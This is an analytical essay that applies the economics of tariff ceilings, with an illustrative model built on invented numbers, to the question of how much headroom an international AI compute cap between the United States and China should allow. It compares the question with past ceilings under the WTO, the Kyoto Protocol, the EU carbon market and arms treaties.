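A cap above present use lets the parties expand the activity they are trying to limit, so anyone who proposes one has to show what the parties gain in return. The main gain is flexibility, since nobody can foresee at signing how much compute a state will need several years later.

Economists have worked out this trade-off between discipline and flexibility most fully for tariffs. Nobody appears to have applied their theory of tariff ceilings to compute, so applying it here is an inference. The compute model below is an illustration with invented numbers.

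### Shocks that could raise a party's need

The most plausible shock is probably an urgent need for cyber defence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually be able to harden all critical infrastructure, but they expect AI systems to be able to carry out attacks before then. A state exposed during that period would want a lot of computing power at short notice.

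Whether defenders would need headroom depends on what the ceiling counts. Using an existing model to find and repair flaws requires no training, so a per-run ceiling would matter only if existing models were not good enough and the defenders had to train a larger one. A ceiling on installed chips might get in the way even if no training were needed.

Safety research could also need more compute than the parties expected. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in models above a certain size, researchers can't reproduce it in smaller ones. The exemption that Scher and colleagues propose for safety evaluations could cover a larger run, if a technical body authorised it and neither the United States nor China vetoed it. An exemption allows less than headroom does, but getting one takes time and requires the party that wants it to persuade its main rival.

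Another possible shock is a serious defect in a widely used model, which might force its developer to retrain it from scratch. That would double the compute needed that year without making any single run larger. Needs can also fall, for example when a project fails or electricity runs short.

These cases have different effects on others. Better cyber defences in one country may protect other countries, whereas a larger run intended to overtake a rival makes the rival less safe. A simple ceiling applies equally to both, and outsiders often can't tell which one a party intends.

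### The theory of tariff ceilings

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to raise their tariffs above stated maximums. *Tariff binding and overhang* (Beshkar, Bond and Rho, 2015) reports that just after the WTO agreement was signed in 1995, actual tariffs were below these maximums in 69% of the product categories for which it had data. This seems odd at first, because governments could see each other's tariffs and could easily have lowered the maximums to match.

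One explanation for why trade agreements set maximum tariffs above current ones is that governments value the freedom to raise tariffs later. When a large country taxes an import, foreign producers receive a lower price for it. The importing government ignores their loss, so it sets a higher tariff than the two countries would choose together. Lowering the maximum tariff reduces this harm but also makes it harder for the importer to respond when its own circumstances change.

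This explanation is based on a model in Bagwell and Staiger's *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2005). Two governments negotiate before either knows how much pressure its domestic producers will put on it. Later, each government observes its own pressure, but not the other's, and sets its tariff. Bagwell and Staiger compare an agreement on an exact tariff with an agreement on a maximum. They prove that the governments prefer a maximum, set it higher than they would set the exact tariff, and apply a tariff below it when pressure is low.

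The first step of the proof turns the best exact tariff into a maximum. A government under heavy pressure still applies that tariff, but one under light pressure now chooses a lower tariff, which benefits both itself and its trading partner. This is already an improvement. The second step raises the maximum, which is too low because it was set to suit the average level of pressure. A maximum makes a difference only when pressure is high, so it should suit the average of those cases alone.

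The gap between a maximum tariff and an exact one can be large. Suppose the weight a government puts on its producers' profits is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 1.6, where 1 means no special favour. Bagwell and Staiger's formulas then give an exact tariff of 0.061 and a maximum of 0.094, on a good that costs about 0.57 under free trade. Governments would apply less than the maximum half the time.

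An even better agreement would let the tariff vary with each government's true need. Amador and Bagwell explain in *Tariff Revenue and Tariff Caps* that this fails when only the government knows its need, because it can exaggerate to get the tariff it wants. A ceiling avoids the problem because no government has to report its need.

That leaves the possibility that some more elaborate rule would do better, and Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, set out to test it. They consider any set of permitted choices, including sets with gaps, and also rules that allow exceptional choices only to those who go through wasteful procedures. In the simplest case they prove that a plain ceiling is best under three main conditions:

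- The party always wants more than is jointly best, and the harm to others depends on what it does rather than on its private need.
- Higher needs are at least as likely as lower ones.
- The party's own payoff curves no more than twice as sharply as the joint payoff.

### A version for compute

Let x be the amount of compute a party uses, in units that make its average use without an agreement equal to a. Its need varies by θ, which only the party can observe and which is equally likely to take any value from −s to s. The party gains

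(a + θ)x − x²/2,

and each unit of its compute costs the other parties e. Left alone, it uses a + θ, the point at which another unit is worth nothing to it. The joint optimum is a + θ − e, since the last unit should be worth as much to the party as it costs the others.

Now suppose the agreement sets a ceiling c. Raising c slightly changes nothing for a party that wants less than c. For a party that wants more, the extra unit is worth a + θ − c to it and costs others e. At the best ceiling these are equal on average across the cases in which the ceiling binds:

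a + (average θ when the ceiling binds) − c = e.

The ceiling binds when θ is between c − a and s, so the average is (c − a + s)/2. Solving for c gives

c = a + s − 2e, if e is below s.

If e is at least s, the ceiling binds whatever the party's need. The average θ is then zero, and the best ceiling is a − e. Beshkar and colleagues find the same kind of corner case for tariffs, where the harm to others is too large, relative to the uncertainty about needs, to justify any flexibility.

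When e is below s, the ceiling binds with probability e/s. The model also meets Amador and Bagwell's three conditions in that range, so no other set of permitted levels would do better on average.

In the table, a = 100 and s = 20, so needs vary by up to 20% either way. The last three columns give the average loss compared with the joint optimum, in the units of the party's payoff.

| Harm per unit (e) | Best ceiling | Headroom | How often it binds | Loss with no agreement | Loss with best exact level | Loss with best ceiling |
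|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | +12 | 20% | 8.0 | 66.7 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 15 | 90 | −10 | 75% | 112.5 | 66.7 | 56.3 |
| 25 | 75 | −25 | 100% | 312.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The case e = 10 illustrates both steps of the proof. The best exact level is 90, but requiring the party to use exactly 90 gives a loss of 66.7, compared with 50 under no agreement. Making 90 a ceiling instead reduces the loss to 50, the same as under no agreement. Raising the ceiling to 100 reduces it to 33.3.

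The ceiling is above average use only if e is less than half of s. Uncertainty about needs therefore justifies headroom only when it is large compared with the harm. Where headroom is justified, the agreement achieves little. At e = 4 the best ceiling removes about an eighth of the loss the parties would suffer without an agreement, compared with almost four-fifths at e = 25. This theory gives a state no reason to accept a generous ceiling if it regards its rival's extra compute as a grave threat.

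Greater uncertainty raises the best ceiling. If s rises from 20 to 30 while e stays at 10, the best ceiling goes from 100 to 110. Amador and Bagwell found the same pattern in their model of tariff revenue, where the uncertainty is about how much a government values the money. By their formula, widening the range of that value from 1–3 to 0.6–3.4, with the same average, raises from 10% to 27% the chance that a government applies a tariff below the maximum.

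The model leaves out growth, which is a serious limitation. If the compute in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, headroom of 12% lasts less than four weeks. For an agreement meant to last several years, *a* would have to be the average need expected over that period. The ceiling could then be well above present use merely to allow for expected growth, without leaving any room for shocks. Suppose present use is 100, expected need is 250, *s* is 50 and *e* is 60. The best ceiling is then 190, which is 90% above present use but still below the lowest possible need of 200.

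### Headroom and the temptation to cheat

No outside power enforces trade agreements, and none would enforce a compute cap between the United States and China. Bagwell and Staiger therefore ask when governments would keep to a tariff ceiling out of self-interest. In their model, a government that exceeds the ceiling gains for one period, and then cooperation ends permanently. The government under the greatest pressure has the most to gain from a breach, so the agreement holds only if even that government values future cooperation more than the gain.

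The compute model gives a similar result for two identical parties. With e = 10 and a ceiling of 100, a party with the highest possible need wants 120 and would gain 200 by using that much. The agreement is worth 16.7 per period to each party, so the party complies only if it values future cooperation at 12 periods' worth or more. Raising the ceiling to 110 halves the agreement's value to 8.3 per period but cuts the gain from a breach to 50, so six periods' worth is enough.

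This is a separate argument for headroom, and it favours a higher ceiling than would be best if both sides were certain to comply. But if a party values future cooperation at less than four periods' worth, no ceiling in the model will hold, however high. Bagwell and Staiger likewise find that sufficiently impatient governments may be unable to sustain any commitment.

The argument also assumes that the other side notices a breach at once and can retaliate. That is reasonable for tariffs, which importers pay openly. A party that expected a secret training run to give it a decisive lead would not worry much about losing future cooperation, so extra headroom would do little to deter it.

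### Charges, ceilings and rising harm

In the compute model, the ceiling would be unnecessary if one party could pay another for the harm it causes. A party charged e for each unit would choose a + θ − e, the joint optimum, without revealing its need. Amador and Bagwell similarly find that governments can improve on a tariff ceiling if they have an efficient enough way to pay each other. In practice, governments rarely settle WTO disputes with money, and China seems very unlikely to pay the United States for permission to train a larger model.

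The comparison with a charge is still useful because it shows which features of the harm make a firm limit valuable. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), considers a regulator that doesn't know exactly what it costs producers to supply something, such as clean air. The regulator can set a price and let producers decide how much to supply, or order a fixed quantity. Weitzman's approximate formula for the advantage of the price is

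Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the producers' marginal cost, C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with output, and B″, which is negative, is the rate at which marginal benefit changes with output. The quantity is better when the benefits curve more sharply than the costs.

Under a compute cap, each party supplies restraint. The cost is what the party gives up, and the benefit is the harm that others avoid. In the compute model C″ is 1, B″ is 0 and σ² is s²/3, so the advantage of a charge over an exact level is 66.7, the figure in the table. If the harm from each further unit of compute rose by h with each unit added, the advantage would be 66.7 × (1 − h), and an exact level would be better once h exceeded 1.

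Weitzman adds that if the cost of restraint tends to be high when its benefit is high, a quantity limit becomes more attractive relative to a price, because a price would let producers exercise less restraint just when it was most valuable. This matters a good deal for AI. A state will probably want a larger run most when a rival is close behind, or when its own models have begun to speed up AI research, and its extra compute is also likely to be most dangerous to others at those times.

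The best amount of headroom can fall sharply when the harm from each unit of compute rises with a party's need for it. With e = 4, if each unit of extra need raises the harm per unit of compute by half a unit, the best ceiling falls from 112 to about 101. If harm rises one for one with need, the ceiling falls to 96. The case for headroom is therefore strongest for shocks such as a new need for cyber defence, where a party's extra compute may do others little harm, and weakest for shocks that come from the race itself.

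Weitzman also finds that prices do better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because those who can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. Tradable allowances offer some of this benefit while keeping the total fixed. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) models such a scheme for AI companies and proves that, under its assumptions, the scheme reduces the FLOP they use.

Trading allowances could give a party room to absorb a shock if the ceiling limited total compute. Trading makes no sense for a ceiling on single runs, because a developer could buy enough allowances to train a model that the agreement is supposed to prevent.

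### The danger level as an upper bound

So far each unit of compute has done about as much harm as the one before. The main fear behind a compute cap, though, is that while a larger run below the danger level may do little harm, a run above it could produce a model that nobody can control. A party can't undo that harm by using less compute the following year, the way a government can undo a tariff's harm by lowering it.

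This is the extreme case of Weitzman's argument, in which the benefit of further restraint changes almost abruptly at a threshold. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an attacker. In such cases the regulator must avoid even small errors, so a firm quantity is much safer than a price.

Suppose the danger level is 105 and e is 10. A party that pays a charge of 10 per unit uses 90 + θ, which exceeds 105 in one case out of eight. A ceiling just below 105 prevents all such cases. A charge of 15 would prevent nearly all of them, but it would also reduce compute in ordinary circumstances, and it would work only if the negotiators had correctly guessed the largest possible shock.

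The best ceiling is then the level that balances discipline against flexibility or the danger level minus a safety margin, whichever is lower. With e = 4, the first of these is 112. If the danger level is 130 and the margin is 10, the second is 120, so the ceiling stays at 112. If the danger level is 115, the ceiling falls to 105 and more than half of the headroom disappears. If the danger level is 105, the ceiling has to be 95, which is below average use, however valuable flexibility might be.

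The size of the margin depends mainly on how uncertain the danger level is. Suppose the level is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 190, and that crossing it harms the other parties by an amount H. Each unit of compute between 90 and 190 then raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point and the expected harm by H/100. Because expected harm now rises steadily instead of jumping at a known level, the earlier formula applies again, with e + H/100 in place of e.

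With e = 4 and H = 500, the harm per unit is 9 and the best ceiling is 102. At H = 1,000, the best ceiling is 92. Once H reaches 1,100, it is 90, the lowest amount of compute at which disaster is possible, and it stays there for any larger H. The party gains about 5,000 on average from its compute, so a disaster that does others harm equal to little more than a fifth of that is enough to remove all headroom, even though the best guess of the danger level, 140, is well above present use.

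This result depends on the low end of the range. If negotiators could rule out any danger below 120, a ceiling of 112 would be safe again. For real training runs, they would need good evidence that the danger level is well above present use, and completed runs can't provide it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related point about oversight thresholds. A threshold above the frontier covers new capabilities that are hard to predict, one at the frontier may already include dangerous capabilities, and one below the frontier is the most cautious but may burden developers needlessly.

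The margin must also allow for sudden drops in the danger level. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, and they warn that such an advance could come with little notice. If the danger level were 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at signing, a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would leave a margin of a factor of five. Another advance as large as the transformer would lower the danger level to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, below the ceiling.

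People can still argue consistently for a cap that leaves room for larger training runs if they think training becomes dangerous only far above the size of today's runs, or if they expect the harm from crossing that level to be serious but recoverable. For people who think crossing it could realistically cause human extinction, the value of that flexibility is too small to matter under any plausible estimates.

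The parties could hold individual training runs at or below their present size and still allow headroom in the total number of chips. A state that faces a wave of cyberattacks may need to run existing models on many more chips, and the harm this does to others probably rises fairly smoothly with the number of chips. However, a party that decided to break the agreement could use the spare chips to train a forbidden model sooner.

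## What happened under earlier ceilings set above use

In the compute model, a party with headroom is assumed to use as much as it wants and ignore the harm to others. Governments' behaviour under past agreements with generous ceilings on tariffs, greenhouse gases and weapons can test that assumption. It also gives some idea of whether headroom persuaded countries to join, helped them through a shock or left the limit with no effect.

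### Unused room in tariff agreements

Trade provides the most evidence, because WTO members report both their tariffs and their ceilings for thousands of product categories. Beshkar and colleagues compared the two for 108 members in 2007.

| Tariff in 2007 | Share of tariff lines | Share of imports by value |
|---|---|---|
| Below the ceiling | 52.6% | 28.0% |
| At the ceiling | 15.3% | 50.9% |
| Above the ceiling | 2.8% | 7.0% |
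| No ceiling agreed | 29.1% | 14.1% |

WTO members set tariffs below their ceilings on more than half of their tariff lines, but these lines covered little more than a quarter of imports. Almost every American, European and Japanese tariff was at its ceiling, which fits the theory that importers with more market power should get less headroom. Developing countries had most of the headroom. Bown (2016), in *What's Left for the WTO?*, counted 45 countries whose ceilings were on average more than 15 percentage points above their tariffs. They could have raised those tariffs by an average of 400% without compensating anyone.

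Negotiators allowed much of this room so that countries would accept ceilings at all. Bacchetta and Piermartini (2011), in *The Value of Bindings*, explain that in the talks that created the WTO, developing countries earned negotiating credit for agreeing to ceilings, even ones far above their tariffs. Nineteen of the 36 least developed countries chose ceilings above 100% when their tariffs averaged about 10%. Mauritanian delegates later recalled choosing their ceilings after officials briefed them for a couple of hours in a Marrakech hotel room. Some of the room appeared later, when governments cut their tariffs for their own reasons and left the ceilings unchanged.

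### What governments do below a tariff ceiling

A government may keep a tariff below its ceiling out of consideration for trading partners, or because it doesn't want a higher one. Nicita, Olarreaga and Silva (2018), in *Cooperation in WTO's Tariff Waters?*, looked for a pattern that would distinguish the two explanations. A government that ignores foreign producers' losses will set higher tariffs on the products where it has most market power, meaning those where its tariff does most to lower the price foreign producers receive. If it bargains with governments that care about their exporters, it will set lower tariffs on those products, because tariffs on them hurt exporters most.

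The study estimated market power product by product and compared tariffs with and without headroom in 92 WTO members. A direct comparison could mislead, because the same political pressure may affect both the tariff and the headroom. The economists therefore used a stand-in for headroom that should not itself affect the tariff, namely whether a tariff at the ceiling would have stopped all imports. Where there was no headroom, tariffs were 16 percentage points lower on products with above-median market power than on the rest. Where there was headroom, they were 18 points higher. The switch came once headroom exceeded one percentage point. About three quarters of tariff lines had more headroom than that, which is the basis for the conclusion that members set more than three quarters of their tariffs non-cooperatively.

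The headline figure is thus a count of tariffs with room above them, and nobody examined the motives behind each one. The result also depends on the stand-in, because without it greater market power went with lower tariffs even where there was headroom. An early draft, *Cooperation in WTO's Tariff Waters* (Nicita, Olarreaga and Silva, 2013), found that governments exploited their market power only where the gap was more than 20%, and suggested that fear of retaliation restrained them where it was smaller. Since the threshold moved so far between versions, the direction of the finding deserves more trust than the exact share.

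Beshkar and Lee (2017), in *How Do Terms-of-Trade Effects Matter for Trade Agreements?*, find that even among ceilings set above the applied tariff, ceilings are lower where the importer has more market power. They therefore reject the idea that countries chose these generous ceilings arbitrarily, since negotiators seem to have allowed the most room where it did the least harm. But they also conclude that governments set whatever tariffs they prefer below the ceiling, which supports the compute model's assumption.

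### Restraint and shocks under tariff ceilings

A ceiling above the current tariff may still restrain a government later. Bacchetta and Piermartini counted how often governments in 119 countries changed their tariffs from one year to the next between 1996 and 2009.

| Gap between ceiling and tariff (percentage points) | Tariffs raised | Tariffs cut |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 1.4% | 17.5% |
| 5 to 10 | 4.5% | 10.4% |
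| 10 to 20 | 4.6% | 16.0% |
| 20 to 30 | 7.4% | 14.5% |
| 30 to 40 | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Over 40 | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| No ceiling | 3.6% | 9.3% |

Bacchetta and Piermartini conclude that the ceiling loses most of its restraining effect once the gap exceeds 30 points. The last row shows that governments raised tariffs that had no ceiling less often than most of those that had one, which appears to weaken the case for ceilings in general. But the countries concerned may differ in other ways, and after allowing for economic conditions and lobbying, the study finds that a ceiling makes an increase less likely.

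Tariffs on lines with a ceiling averaged about 9%, so a ceiling 30 points above that was more than four times the tariff actually charged. That multiple can't be carried over to compute, because governments cut more tariffs than they raised in every year but one, and the unused room tended to grow. But if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a ceiling at four times present use would start to bind in about ten months.

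Governments did use headroom to respond to shocks, but not often. Jakubik and Piermartini (2019), in *How WTO Commitments Tame Uncertainty*, studied 129 members from 1996 to 2011. The average member raised 126 of its 5,764 tariffs in a year. Increases were more common after larger surges in imports, and the amount of room made the most difference after the largest surges. Jakubik and Piermartini estimate that without ceilings, governments would have been 4.5 times as likely to raise tariffs after a shock, and the share of world trade affected would have risen from about 1% to 10.5%. These estimates are rough because they are extrapolated from how governments behaved under ceilings.

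They attribute part of the restraint to reputation, because a government that raises a tariff looks less committed to open trade even if it stays within its ceiling. They accept that tariffs may be higher than they should be, as Nicita and colleagues found, but argue that ceilings still make tariffs more predictable. Both can be true, but for compute the level matters more than predictability. Exporters benefit from knowing the worst tariff they might face, whereas a state gains little from knowing the size of its rival's next run if that run is too dangerous.

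The financial crisis of 2008 was the biggest shock of the period. In *Is Protectionism on the Rise?*, Kee, Constantinescu and Nicita (2013) found no widespread increase in protection across about 100 countries. They named Russia, Argentina, Turkey and China among the few that raised tariffs on major imports. Russia had not yet joined the WTO and had no ceiling, and China's ceilings left it almost no headroom. The episode therefore shows little about headroom, except that most countries that had it did not rush to use it. Kuenzel (2019) finds that countries with less headroom make more use of temporary duties, which can lawfully exceed the ceiling.

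The recent American record is less reassuring. US ceilings average less than 4% and leave practically no headroom. According to Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues* (2026), the average effective US tariff rose from 2.3% in January 2025 to 7.2% in May 2026, with steel and aluminium products at 41.2%. Increases of that size almost certainly took many tariffs past their ceilings. The average was even higher before the US Supreme Court ruled against one group of the new tariffs in February 2026. Higher ceilings would have made some of these increases lawful, but no less harmful to exporters.

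### Kyoto's surplus allowances

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries emission allowances for 2008 to 2012, set as a percentage of their emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Russia and Ukraine received 100%. Their economies had collapsed after 1990, so when they signed they were already emitting far less than the protocol would allow. Russia was allowed about 16.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over the five years and emitted roughly 11 billion. Ukraine was allowed 4.6 billion and emitted about 2 billion. Together they had some 8 billion tonnes to spare, more than the European Union emitted in a year and a half.

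The Kyoto Protocol is the clearest case of headroom helping to win participation. It could take effect only once countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States withdrew in 2001, that was impossible without Russia, which accounted for about 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia's spare allowances made ratification cheap and potentially profitable, since it could sell them. They probably weren't enough on their own, because Russia also obtained the European Union's support for its entry into the WTO in 2004.

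Russia and Ukraine could meet their limits without reducing emissions, so the limits had no direct effect on them. Their spare allowances could also weaken the limits on other countries, because each one sold let the buyer emit another tonne. Many buyers avoided these allowances for that reason, although Japan bought some from Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine also issued most of the credits for emission-cutting projects under one of the protocol's schemes. Each credit used up one of the host country's allowances, but a country with billions to spare had little reason to check that a project had cut emissions.

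The headroom existed because the ceiling was based on use measured seven years before the signing. The collapse had already happened by the time of the signing, so the headroom did not absorb a shock. In 2012 the parties agreed on rules for a second period that would cancel any allowances above a country's recent average emissions. Russia declined to take a target for that period. An agreement that removes headroom may therefore lose a party that joined because of it.

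An out-of-date baseline would have the opposite effect on compute. Use is growing, so a ceiling equal to the largest training run of seven years ago would be far below present use. The Kyoto problem would arise if negotiators based the ceiling on a forecast and growth then slowed. If countries could trade allowances for total compute, a state with a surplus could sell it to the state closest to the danger level.

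### The EU's carbon market

The European Union's emissions trading system began in 2005. Power stations and factories must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the number of allowances sets the ceiling. For the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, national governments proposed how many to issue. They had no verified figures for what each plant emitted and relied heavily on companies' own estimates. Each government also had reason to be generous to its own industry.

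The first verified figures, published in the spring of 2006, showed that plants had received about 4% more allowances in 2005 than they needed. Within weeks, the price of an allowance fell from around €30 to less than half that. Companies couldn't keep first-phase allowances for the second phase, so by the end of 2007 an allowance cost a few cents, and the ceiling no longer gave anyone a reason to cut emissions. The headroom was unintended, and it didn't bring anyone into the system because membership was compulsory.

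States setting a first compute cap would also have to rely on rough outside estimates of each other's training runs and on declarations from parties that gain by overstating their use. The carbon market's first phase failed, but it produced verified emissions figures, which the European Commission used to demand lower national totals for the second phase. A compute agreement could likewise begin with a short period of inspected declarations, but it would have to hold training at a safe level in the meantime. The carbon market didn't have to do this, because a few years of excess emissions add only slightly to the total in the atmosphere.

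The second phase, from 2008 to 2012, had a tighter ceiling, but the recession cut industrial output and emissions fell well below it. Companies also brought in large numbers of cheap credits from projects abroad. Because the ceiling was fixed and companies could this time save unused allowances, the surplus outlasted the drop in demand. By 2013 they held about 2 billion spare allowances, roughly a year's emissions. The price fell below €5.

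The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million allowances and then created the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. If the number of allowances in circulation exceeded 833 million, the reserve reduced future auctions by a set share of that number, initially 24% a year. It released allowances if the number fell below 400 million. The price of an allowance had passed €80 by the end of 2021, though stricter climate targets and expensive gas also contributed. At the start of 2023 the EU cancelled about 2.5 billion of the allowances in the reserve.

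The reserve shows that parties can agree in advance on a formula for taking back unused allowances. But it worked inside a union with common courts and majority voting, which the United States and China do not share. Carrying over unused compute allowances would also be more dangerous than carrying over carbon allowances. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whether a company emits it this year or next, but a given amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year as algorithms improve. So if a cap limits total compute per year, unused amounts should expire.

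### Naval and nuclear limits

Arms treaties are closer to a compute cap in one respect, because rivals sign them to limit what each can do to the other. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 set some limits below use at the time and others above it. It limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan to 315,000. The parties scrapped or cancelled dozens of these ships to comply and, with a few exceptions, built no new ones until the 1930s. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the others promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, so concessions other than headroom can also win a reluctant party's consent.

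The Washington treaty set the ceiling for aircraft carriers far above existing fleets. It allowed the United States 135,000 tons when the country's only carrier was a small converted coal ship. The United States completed two unfinished battlecruisers as carriers, and by the mid-1930s it had built or ordered almost the full amount. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, larger than nearly all cruisers then in service, but did not limit their number. The naval powers soon began building to that maximum, and in 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan had to agree on limits for their cruiser fleets as a whole. Japan gave notice in December 1934 to end the Washington treaty, which lapsed two years later.

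The cruiser clause resembles a cap on the size of single training runs that doesn't limit their number. In both cases a party can have as many cruisers or runs as it can afford, each just under the maximum. The comparison is imperfect because the treaty probably helped create the demand for 10,000-ton cruisers, while AI developers want larger runs with or without a cap.

SALT I, signed in May 1972, left the United States and the Soviet Union little room to add missile launchers. It froze land-based launchers for five years, including those under construction, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could go from 740 submarine launchers to 950 and the United States from 656 to 710, but only by retiring older launchers one for one. The Soviet Union did this, and the United States stayed at 656. However, the agreement did not limit warheads, and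 both sides were learning to put several on one missile. American warheads increased by thousands over the decade while the number of launchers hardly changed. The agreement expired in October 1977, but both governments kept observing its limits informally until the United States gave them up in 1986.

A compute cap that ignored post-training or synthetic data would leave a similar loophole. Parties could comply with the cap while their models became more dangerous through whatever it did not count.

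New START, signed in 2010, left the United States and Russia with very different amounts of room under its limits, which became binding in February 2018. The figures below come from the data the two countries exchanged.

| | Limit | US, 2011 | Russia, 2011 | US, 2018 | Russia, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 652 | 527 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,350 | 1,444 |
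| Launchers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 800 | 779 |

Russia could have deployed 179 more missiles and bombers under New START, but it added only six. It was retiring old missiles about as fast as it could build new ones, so the extra room made little practical difference. Its warhead count rose to almost 1,800 in 2016, but it made cuts in time for the deadline. The United States made most of the reductions and still ended below two of the three limits. Headroom may have made the treaty easier for Russia to accept, but Russia still suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It said it would continue to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

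*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) lists several advantages of the American-Soviet treaties. Only two states needed to agree, the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime, and under SALT I each side could use its own intelligence to check the other's compliance. A compute cap between the United States and China might share the first two. The third is doubtful, because a satellite can count missile silos but can't tell what a data centre is computing. The paper also observes that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because each side already had enough to destroy the other and a hundred extra missiles would have changed little. With AI, either side may believe that one larger training run could give it a decisive lead.

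## How headroom should depend on a party's share of compute

New START's equal limits left Russia with room to build and forced the United States to cut. Identical limits on total compute would affect the United States and China even more unequally, because the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. The economics of tariff ceilings suggests that a party should get less headroom the more its extra use harms others. This rule fits the tariff record fairly well but applies only partly to compute.

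### Market power and the best tariff ceiling

Beshkar and colleagues measure a country's market power by ω, roughly the percentage by which the foreign price of a product falls when the country buys 1% less of it.

The extra, privately known weight that a government gives its own producers' profits is θ. A third quantity, η, measures what protection costs at home. It is larger when buyers respond strongly to price and when imports are large compared with domestic production. Left alone, the government sets a tariff of

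(ηω + θ) / (η − θ),

while the best tariff for both countries together is

θ / (η − θ).

The difference, ηω/(η − θ), comes entirely from market power. A country with no market power would choose the jointly best tariff even without a ceiling, and a ceiling could only prevent it from doing so.

As in the compute model, the best ceiling balances costs and benefits across the cases in which it binds. A government with more market power wants a higher tariff at every level of political pressure, so a given ceiling binds even when the pressure is mild. This lowers the average pressure across the binding cases, which justifies a lower ceiling. Headroom therefore shrinks, both because the ceiling is lower and because the government's preferred tariff is higher.

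Beyond a certain level of market power, the tariff is always at the ceiling. If m is the average value of θ and l is its lowest possible value, this happens when

ω ≥ (m − l) / (η − m).

The numerator is the gap between the average and the lowest possible pressure for protection, so it grows with uncertainty about the government's needs. The denominator is the domestic cost of protection minus the average pressure for it. A country should therefore get no headroom once its market power is large compared with the uncertainty about its needs, after allowing for what protection costs at home.

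The table applies these formulas to an invented case in which η is 2 and θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.4. The threshold for ω is then 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11.

| Market power (ω) | Tariffs the government would choose | Best ceiling | How often it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 25% | 25% | Only at the highest pressure |
| 0.05 | 5% to 31% | 19% | 42% |
| 0.11 | 11% to 39% | 11% | Always |
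| 0.20 | 20% to 50% | 11% | Always |

Past the threshold, the ceiling is the best fixed tariff for average pressure. That tariff doesn't depend on ω, so more market power no longer lowers the ceiling.

### What the tariff data show

Beshkar and colleagues tested these predictions on a dataset of 412,013 tariff lines. For their main estimate, they used 271,262 of these lines, from 97 countries, and measured a country's market power by its share of world imports of the product. Moving from the median share to the 75th percentile lowers the ceiling by about 4.4 percentage points. This is 15% of the average ceiling (28.9%) and nearly 18% of the median (25%), although they describe it as 15% of the median.

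A high tariff reduces imports, which could produce the same pattern even if negotiators ignored market power. To address this, the economists used stand-ins for import share, including how much a product varies between producers and the country's market power in related products, and the estimated effect roughly doubled.

A more demanding test compares tariff lines that had headroom at some point since 1995 with lines that had always been at the ceiling. In the first group, ceilings were lower where market power was greater, but there was no detectable relationship in the second. We would not expect that difference if powerful importers had simply negotiated lower tariffs everywhere.

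Few countries have as little headroom as the United States, the European Union and Japan. Five countries had more than 90% of their tariff lines at the ceiling in 2007, while the median country had 5%. History could explain some of this, because rich countries were expected to concede much more than poor ones in the trade rounds before 1995. But the relationship also appears within each group. It is stronger among the developed countries and weak among the 17 newer WTO members in the sample.

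According to Beshkar and Lee, Ludema and Mayda (2013) predict the opposite, that negotiated tariffs should rise with the importer's market power. WTO members must generally offer the same tariff to all other members, so a small exporter can stay out of the talks and still benefit from a cut that others negotiate. The importer then bargains with only some of the countries it harms, and the agreed tariff still reflects part of its market power. This effect should be weaker where a few large exporters supply most of the imports and have reason to take part.

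Beshkar and Lee combine the two theories in one model. If exporters representing a fraction φ of the trade take part, headroom disappears when

φω / (1 + ω) > (m − l) / (η − l).

In the invented case, halving participation from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold for ω from 0.11 to 0.25.

Their data support both effects but suggest that the need for flexibility matters more. Ceilings fall with market power on tariff lines that have had headroom and rise with it on lines that never have. Ceilings are also lower where exporters are more concentrated. Ludema and Mayda found that tariffs rose with market power, but they measured market power by how differentiated a product is, which is the same for every country, and used the tariffs countries charged rather than the ones they had negotiated. With other measures, Beshkar and Lee find a negative relationship even in a similar group of countries.

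### Who holds the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute was between 60% and 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter's summary of Epoch AI's data. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its share nearly doubles if a treaty counts chips without adjusting for their speed.

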